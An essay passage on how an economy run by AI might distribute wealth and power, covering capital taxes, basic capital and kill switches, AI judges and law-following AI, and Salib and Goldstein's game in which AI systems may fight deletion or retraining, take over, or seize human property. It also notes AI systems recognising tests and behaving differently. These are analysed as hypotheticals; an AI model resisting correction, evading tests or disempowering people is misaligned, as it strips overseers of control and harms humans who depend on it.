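If everyone then saved the same share of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95, while the highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich save more and have access to better investments. Suppose one family has $10 million, another has $100,000, and both earn 10 percent a year. The richer family reinvests everything, while the poorer one spends half its return and reinvests the rest. After fifty years the poorer family's wealth has grown to about $1.15 million, but the richer family has about 1,000 times as much, up from 100 times at the start. After a century it has more than 10,000 times as much. In this sense inequality can grow without limit, even though the Gini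 coefficient can't rise above 1.

The same would happen between countries. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines that make their workers more productive. If those workers no longer added much, each country's income would depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

The argument assumes that property survives long enough for the inequality to build up. In *Dos Capital*, a reply on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises and lists the ones that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital, they must be able to make sensible decisions about it, and everyone must respect their claims, however large those become. He thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold. Like Millidge, he expects AI systems to end up with most capital if the law lets them own property.

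Mowshowitz also quotes Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, who finds it odd that AI could become so powerful and still be subject to human control and the property law of 2025. Thompson considers it more realistic that people would lose control of the AI. If they kept control, he expects the resulting abundance to change what people mean by property.

These replies don't refute Trammell and Patel, whose argument is conditional. Even if the law protected owners perfectly, most people would own too little to have any influence, and many would own nothing to live on.

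Mowshowitz worries that great wealth turns into political power. He doesn't mind the inequality itself, and would gladly be a thousand times richer while somebody else owned a galaxy, as long as he could enjoy his wealth in peace. For Brennick's former welder, inequality and political power are hard to separate, because the people with that power would decide whether his income continued.

### Taxing an economy without wages

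Trammell and Patel recommend a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that this could hurt the people it is meant to help. He assumes that savers require a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that, they spend their money instead of investing it, so firms have fewer machines and pay lower wages.

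Suppose savers insist on 5 percent, and an economy has to have four times as much capital to produce twice as much. In the long run, each worker's position might be:

| | No tax | 50% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| Output per worker | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Wage | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Payment from the tax | $0 | $12,500 |
| Worker's total income | $50,000 | $37,500 |

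The worker ends up worse off even though the government gives him all the money from the tax. This happens only over time, because owners can't unbuild the machines they already have, and only if savers won't accept a lower return. But as long as people live mainly on wages, it is a good reason to be careful with such a tax.

A person with neither a job nor capital would have nothing to lose from a tax, so almost any tax would be better for him than none. Taxes would also slow growth. If machines return 20 percent a year and owners reinvest everything, the stock of capital grows about 237-fold in thirty years. It grows about 66-fold if the government takes a quarter of the return and spends it on people's living costs.

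Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income would ever reach zero. If AI equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year because better equipment replaces it, and savers want a 3 percent return after that loss, owners will keep adding machines only if new ones return more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist. If the return ever falls below that, workers keep some share of income, perhaps 20 or 30 percent. Robots that could build copies of themselves within a year would return well over 33 percent, at least until they ran short of land or energy. Albrecht is right that the path to a zero share matters, since a country could spend decades partway along it, and a badly designed tax would still lower wages during that time.

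Capital can also leave the country. Suppose an investor has $1 million in machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax on capital. She leaves her existing machines in place but invests all her returns in the other country. At a return of 5 percent, the other country would have twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. At 100 percent, it would take about seven months. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need an international agreement, which would be harder to enforce than today's. In 2010 the United States made Switzerland give up much of its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to uncooperative banks. A tax haven full of robots that build more robots might soon have too large an economy for such a threat to work.

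Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, and taxing land and other natural resources doesn't discourage anyone from building machines. But the tax can't raise more than those resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of world income. Trammell and Patel conclude that it couldn't keep inequality down. It might still support people well, because if the economy became twenty times as large, 5 percent of it would equal everything the world produces today.

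They also propose taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax does less to discourage saving than a tax on the living. Mowshowitz replies that very rich people in such a future might not die.

North and Weingast's lenders wanted a government that couldn't take their money, whereas a population without wages would need one that could keep taxing owners every year. A constitution might try to protect both owners and recipients by fixing the tax rate and the right to payment. But if the owners are powerful and the recipients aren't, the government will find it much easier to break its promise to the recipients.

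### Who would hold the assets

Trammell and Ho compare proposals for sharing out the money, leaving aside how to raise it. They order the proposals by how much control each would give people over capital. The proposals in this table are theirs, and the last two columns show what each would mean for someone with no labour to withhold.

| Proposal | Who holds the assets | Who could stop the payments | What protects the recipient |
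|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Private owners | The owners | The owners' agreements with one another |
| Universal basic income: cash for everyone | Private owners, who pay tax | The legislature | Votes |
| Universal basic services: free housing, food and care | The state holds the services, private owners the rest | The legislature, or officials who let the services decline | Votes |
| Sovereign wealth fund: a state fund that pays dividends | The state | The government, by changing the payout or spending the fund | Votes, and any rules that protect the fund |
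| Universal basic capital: shares for everyone | Each citizen | Company boards, or a state that confiscates the shares | Courts, and other shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen, who can also shut down some equipment | The same, at the risk of a shutdown | The threat to stop production |

Philanthropy could last if rich owners refused to do business with any owner who stopped giving. But they could drop this condition whenever they renegotiated, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

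A basic income is simple, and people can spend it as they like, but a government can halve it in a single budget. Voters can punish such a cut while elections still decide who governs, so Mowshowitz goes too far in describing even government payments to people with no leverage as charity. Free services are just as easy to cut, and a government can also reduce them quietly, for example by not repairing free housing.

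A sovereign wealth fund owns shares itself, so it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad. Trammell and Ho mention Alaska, whose oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend, and Norway, whose fund pays for public services. Politicians can still cut these payments. Alaska's fund was well known and had paid residents every year since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto.

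Under universal basic capital, the shares belong to citizens. A government that wanted them back would have to take property openly from millions of people, instead of passing a smaller budget. The owners of large fortunes might also object, because a court that cancelled the welder's shares could cancel theirs. But this protection is incomplete. Edward I could take one group's property while he bargained with another, and a government could use a share register to take from small holders and spare large ones. A company's board could also reinvest all the profits and pay no dividends, unless citizens had enough votes to replace it.

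People might sell their shares too soon, as Russians did with their vouchers, so Trammell and Ho consider limits on selling. Children born later would also need shares, and someone would have to supply them every year, so people would again depend on a legislature that could refuse.

Trammell and Ho illustrate the principle with their most extreme case, kill switches. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and a device that could direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then stop production as strikers do now. In a country of 100 million adults whose switches covered half of all machines, one person could stop only a 200-millionth of production, so people would have to act together. New machines would need switches too. If the stock of machines doubled every year and no new ones had switches, the old switches would cover less than 2 percent of production after five years.

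Trammell and Patel make a related argument about democracy. People can have power because production depends on them or because they can destroy things, and AI might give many more people destructive power, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope society could find a safer way to spread power as widely. Kulveit replied, in a comment on their essay, that such weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He added that a government that feared its citizens for this reason would want to have fewer of them or watch them more closely. His second point also applies to kill switches, because any government or company would try to remove a switch that could shut it down.

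The best time to ask for these arrangements is before they become necessary. Brennick's welder, the people who build data centres and the engineers who train AI systems can all still strike. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, nineteenth-century workers used a temporary threat to obtain a lasting share of power. Workers today could demand shares with votes, or a fund whose payout a legislature can't change on its own. If they accepted only a promise of cash, the government could reconsider it once their strikes no longer mattered.

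## AI systems as judges, enforcers and parties to contracts

A rule that stops a legislature from cutting a fund's payout works only if courts enforce it and the government obeys them. If AI replaced all human labour, AI systems would do the work of judges, police officers and soldiers. They might also own property and make contracts. People's savings would then depend on whether AI systems respected the law, including the parts that protect humans.

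### When AI writes and applies the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives several examples of governments already using AI for legal work. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI for national legislation, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. People still passed the laws and signed the opinions. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, considers what would happen if AI systems far faster and more capable than lawyers did this work with little or no oversight.

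Laws could change too fast for people to follow. For example, an AI regulator could revise the safety rules for pumps every hour, using the latest accident reports. Each revision might be an improvement, but a pump that was legal when a welder started work on it could be illegal by the time he finished. The rules might also require precautions against more risks than any human could keep track of, or rest on reasoning that no human could understand.

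An AI regulator could also set a separate limit for each company and adjust it continuously. Such limits would be neither general nor public, and Kolt argues that they would be arbitrary power rather than law. Brennick wouldn't know whether its limit was strict because its pumps were dangerous or because one of its founders had criticised a minister.

Some of these problems have simple remedies. A legislature could let AI draft rules all year but bring them into force only twice a year, after publishing them. Incomprehensible reasoning is harder to remedy, because an AI judge's plain-language summary might leave out what decided the case.

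AI could make the law more consistent, which Kolt concedes might strengthen the rule of law. Human judges differ in temperament and get tired, so identical claims may get different rulings. Hearings before an AI judge might also be cheap. A worker wouldn't pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover $400 in unpaid wages, but might well bring the claim if a hearing cost $5.

But consistency also spreads mistakes. Only a few AI models are good enough for such work, so the system that drafts a statute and the one that interprets it may be built on the same model. Kolt calls the likely result a "legal monoculture". Appeals would lose much of their value, since if a dairy lost because the model misread a statute, the higher court would probably misread it the same way.

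AI systems might also help write the rules that apply to them. Kolt suggests that an AI drafter could loosen the rules on cryptocurrency because AI agents use it for payments. As a precedent, he cites the document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, which credits several Claude models as contributors and says they often supplied first drafts. This is weak evidence of AI making its own law, because Anthropic's staff decided what to keep, but it does show that people may voluntarily let AI do the drafting.

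### Enforcement without gaps

Police catch only some of the people who break the law, and legislators set penalties with that in mind. Suppose a delivery driver exceeds the speed limit 260 times a year and is caught once and fined $100. If AI systems watched every road and caught him every time, the same fine would cost him $26,000 a year. To keep his yearly total at $100, the legislature would have to cut the fine to about 38 cents.

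Lower fines wouldn't solve every problem with perfect enforcement. Kolt worries that it would end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to change. Some American states, for example, treated gay sex as a crime until the Supreme Court struck those laws down in 2003. The police rarely enforced them, so many couples could live together and campaign openly, whereas perfect enforcement might have put the campaigners in prison.

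A government that could detect every violation could still choose which ones to punish. If nearly everybody breaks some rule each month, whoever directs the AI system would have a valid charge against almost anyone they chose to prosecute. They wouldn't need to corrupt judges to get convictions, because the defendants would be guilty. Kolt mentions that authoritarian governments could use this against dissidents, and that AI companies could direct their systems to overlook violations that suit their business.

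### Officials who can refuse

A ruler who wants to arrest ten thousand opponents needs police officers, drivers, jailers and clerks, and any of them may refuse or warn the victims. Many countries require soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

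One person's refusal is often not enough to stop an order. Refusal works best when a ruler can't find enough replacements. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him and the troops went in under other officers.

AI soldiers and officials that followed every order would remove this check. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976, when a programmer's troops existed only in software, that no emperor had ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does.

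Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed law-following AI, which developers would train to obey the law even when its user orders otherwise. A police system of this kind would refuse to arrest someone without legal grounds, as a good officer would. Kolt explains the idea with two theories of why people obey the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about penalties. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that in a working legal system people also treat rules as standards they ought to meet. Penalties may not deter an AI system, and people may be unable to impose them on one more capable than they are. Developers would therefore have to give AI systems something like the attitude Hart described.

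Developers can already test whether AI agents commit insider trading or fraud in simulated jobs, and an explicit instruction to obey the law sometimes improves the results. Kolt points out that, when he wrote, the absolute constraints in Claude's constitution did not include obeying the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that every AI model could in principle have a constitution that starts with the same mandatory section. Kolt suggests that this section could require models to obey the law.

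It would be hard to know whether the training had worked. AI systems often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and a very capable one might break the law in ways its testers couldn't detect. Other AI systems could help with the testing, but people would then have to trust those systems.

Even an AI system that obeyed the law perfectly would not fully check a ruler's power, because a ruler with a compliant legislature can change the law before giving the order. A system that obeyed only the law would have enforced the Nazi government's race laws of 1935, which were formally valid. Officials who helped the victims of those laws were following their conscience.

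Officials also disagree about what the law means. An AI system that relied on its own interpretation could overrule an elected government, while one that accepted the government's interpretation would refuse few orders. Deferring to the courts seems the best compromise, but it protects people only if the courts are independent, which is doubtful if the judges are copies of the same model.

Some harmful acts are legal because nobody thought to forbid them. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to find the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people may never notice. Laws written for humans also rely on tests such as what a reasonable person would have done or whether the accused had a guilty mind, and it is unclear how either test would apply to software.

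Still, a law-following system would have one advantage over General Xu. If every police robot in the country ran on a model that refused unlawful arrests, the ruler couldn't look for a more obedient officer. He would have to retrain or replace the model. The check would be only as strong as the rules on who may change the model, so several independent bodies would have to approve each change.

### What an AI system would need to be a legal party

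An AI system can't currently make a contract in its own name. The law generally attributes automated contracts to whoever uses the software, and several American states have barred AI from having legal personality. Hadfield and Koh suggest two solutions, registering each agent to a person who is liable for it or giving the agent legal personality and its own assets, but either would need further rules.

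An AI agent's assets would have to be large enough to deter it from cheating. Suppose an agent owns $50,000 and could gain $200,000 by cheating the other party to a contract and moving the money out of reach. Even if a court seized the agent's $50,000, the agent would be $150,000 better off. The law could limit how much an agent may owe at any time, or require insurance.

Trading partners would also want to know how an agent had behaved before. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that breaks one contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. A permanent record punishes cheats, but it can also steer all business towards a few agents with long histories. The system may not work if agents can falsify their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which cooperation always breaks down if participants who can manipulate their records also live for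 a long time. This could apply to AI agents, which might operate for centuries.

Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to need something like professional licences. An agent might need special training before practising law or managing a power grid, and might be allowed to trade only on platforms that record what it does. They leave open whether governments or private bodies should issue the licences. If some agents are too hard for humans to monitor, the only safe rule may be to keep them out of the market.

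### Salib and Goldstein's game

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that AI systems should have contract and property rights because these rights would make humans safer. Most other proposals for AI rights are based on the welfare of the AI.

Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can plan strategically and whose goals differ somewhat from ours. These systems would have some chance of defeating humanity, but couldn't be sure of it. Under present law, such a system is a company's property. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company has a strong incentive to delete or retrain it. The company gets the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old system fights back.

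They model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Either can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack, so an ordinary software update might be one. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

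If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects the worst. A peace treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, the loser would have no court in which to sue.

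Salib and Goldstein also examine a right not to be deleted. Suppose this right makes humans treat an obedient AI better, so that it gets 1,500 and they keep 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to a war that would give it 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if the victor's total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment leaves humans with less.

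Trade is different because both sides gain. Suppose an AI system wants computing power and people want a vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, whoever delivers first may get nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one side keeps it, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each side therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, which is the same dilemma on a small scale. If a court makes cheats pay damages, each side gets 2 when only one keeps the bargain, so both do better by keeping it.

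A successful attack gains 5,000 and a trade gains each side only 3, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that enforceable contracts make lasting peace more valuable than victory. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. They would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve its own abilities, because each could suddenly change the balance of power.

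### What the result depends on

The comparison between 5,001 and 5,000 leaves out what a player earns by trading before it attacks. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a player that trades for years and then attacks ends up with 5,000 in total. If it kept its earlier gains, it could collect 3 a trade for as long as that was useful and then attack for another 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein's three-round example shows the effect. Each successful trade is worth 4 to each side, a one-sided attack gives the attacker 10, and a mutual attack gives each side 2. Trading for three rounds earns each side 12, more than the 10 from attacking at the start. But a player that trades for two rounds, keeps the 8 it has earned and attacks in the third finishes with 18. Both would therefore attack in the last round. Knowing this, both would attack in the second round, and so in the first. Peace can survive only if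 neither side knows which trade will be the last, and Salib and Goldstein say that their result needs an indefinite number of trades.

The future also has to be valuable enough. They leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were necessary. But discounting can be steep enough that no number of trades would suffice. If each trade counts for 99.9 percent as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. At 99.99 percent it is worth 30,000. Billions of quick trades would help, because little time passes between them. An AI system that expected its owner to retrain it next month would expect to gain much less from future trades.

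The prize might also grow. After 10,000 trades each side has gained 30,000, and a victor could seize some of the loser's gains. Future trade would then have to become more valuable as both sides got richer.

Contracts also don't remove the possibility that both sides attack out of fear. If the AI is going to attack, humans still do better by attacking too. How confident a player must be that the other will stay peaceful depends on the total value of future trade:

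| Value of future trade to each side | Confidence needed to choose peace |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 91% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 14,000 | 10% |

Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply this confidence. If humans gave AI systems rights while still able to dominate them easily, they would be giving something up, which would show that they meant it. This is plausible, but a legislature could later repeal the rights, and the AI systems would have to judge how likely that was.

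Some evidence suggests that trade between groups of people prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other had less violence between them, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the European powers also traded heavily with one another before they went to war in 1914. Both sides in these cases were also human and needed roughly the same things to live, so the evidence may not apply to trade between humans and AI systems.

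The balance of power also affects how much humans can keep in a peaceful settlement with AI. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from the war, so any division that gives both more than that is better. If the AI instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, it can expect 76 percent and humans 4 percent. Peace is then better for both sides if humans keep between 4 and 24 percent, compared with between 40 and 60 percent when the odds are even.

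Property rights could make AI systems more powerful by letting them buy weapons or chips with their earnings. Salib and Goldstein would ban such purchases and base the penalty on how much power the AI gained from the violation, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. People could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. Losing that production would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt humans, but the system would also be a valuable target for saboteurs and hostile governments.

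### Whether humans would still have something to sell

Peace through trade requires humans to have something that AI systems want. Humans could sell resources at first, but Salib and Goldstein concede that these sales end once AI systems own the resources. After that, humans need to sell their labour.

One argument from comparative advantage is that AI systems might hire people even if the AI systems could do every job better. For example, an AI might have the sole goal of finding prime numbers. It could guide a robot to repair its servers, but that would use computing time it needs for finding primes, so it might pay a person to do the repairs instead. Copying itself would not necessarily remove this limit, because each copy needs chips to run on, and chips can stay scarce.

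The argument works only if the scarce resource is something people don't use up. Suppose a repair takes a robot one hour of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of energy, while a human repairer uses no chip time but needs 20 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and travel.

| | Robot's cost | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips scarce: $100 per chip-hour, $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $100.20 | $2 |
| Energy scarce: $1 per chip-hour, $10 per kilowatt-hour | $21 | $200 |

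In the first case, the AI hires the person. In the second, it prefers the robot and has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, for example by developing fusion power. Such an AI might also find a way to make chips cheap, which would remove the reason to hire anyone.

If AI replaced all human labour, people would have no labour to sell that anyone needed. Salib and Goldstein's game therefore describes an economy that has not yet reached that point. It may offer a good reason to keep the peace during the transition, but people who no longer work would need some other protection.

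### Humans who own things but do no work

Guive Assadi, who has written in favour of property rights for AI, proposes such a protection. Humans would need only to own assets, and AI systems would respect their ownership in order to protect capital markets. An AI that invests its earnings needs to know that nobody will take them. If AI systems confiscated the shares of Brennick's retired engineer, every other shareholder might fear losing their own.

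A rough calculation shows when this fear would be enough to deter a seizure. Suppose AI systems own 95 percent of all assets, humans own 5 percent, and investors want a return of 5 percent a year. If the AI systems seized the human share and this frightened investors into demanding 6 percent, an asset with a fixed income would lose a sixth of its value. The AI systems would then own everything, but their assets would be worth only 83 percent of the original total, down from 95 percent before the seizure. If the required return rose only to 5.1 percent, their assets would be worth about 98 percent of the original total, so they would gain. They would lose if the required return rose by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

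The strongest reply to the argument that seizing human property would frighten investors is that AI systems could honour one another's property and not ours. AI investors would then have little to fear, since only humans would lose their property. Rulers have singled out one group of owners before. When Edward I expelled the Jews from England in 1290, he seized their houses and the debts owed to them.

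AI systems might find it easier to trust one another than humans. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that can read each other's source code before they decide what to do. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each can check that the other will cooperate if it does. Humans have no source code to show, so they couldn't join such an agreement.

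Assadi argues that today's AI systems would have a selfish reason to defend everyone's property, because they will become obsolete too. If a system helps take property from humans because they are no longer useful, a better system could use that precedent against it in ten years. This is Assadi's argument at its most convincing, but it assumes that each generation of systems has separate interests. A system whose only goal was to find prime numbers might give everything to a successor that found them faster.

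Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in such an economy to pensioners. Taxpayers keep supporting pensioners even though most no longer work and younger people could easily overpower them. If AI systems became part of our legal and political order, they might support us in the same way. Assadi's argument relies on what AI owners would lose by seizing property, and Patel's on taxes and transfers that continue after the recipients stop producing.

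Supporting people could become very cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, giving everyone today's average income would take a thousandth of output. But a low cost doesn't give anyone a motive to pay it. Salib and Goldstein observe that many consumers will pay only a little to reduce the suffering of farm animals, even though they know the suffering is real.

Pensioners have advantages that humans who depend on AI systems for support might lack. They vote, and they are the parents of the people who pay. Unlike a taxpayer, an AI system also can't expect to need the same support one day.

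Humans might keep the vote and deny it to AI. They would then depend on AI labour for their income but still control public budgets. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in most elections, so property rights don't have to come with political rights.

Groups that lost their economic power have rarely kept their political power for long. In 1909, long after industry had overtaken farming, Britain's House of Lords, which represented the great landowners, still had the power to block a budget, and used it against one that taxed land. Two years later Parliament took away its veto over such bills. The Lords gave way partly because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them. The landowners still lived under a government run by people much like themselves. But human voters who had lost their economic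 power to AI would also rely on AI systems to collect taxes, judge disputes and command the police, so their votes would count only if those systems acted on the result.
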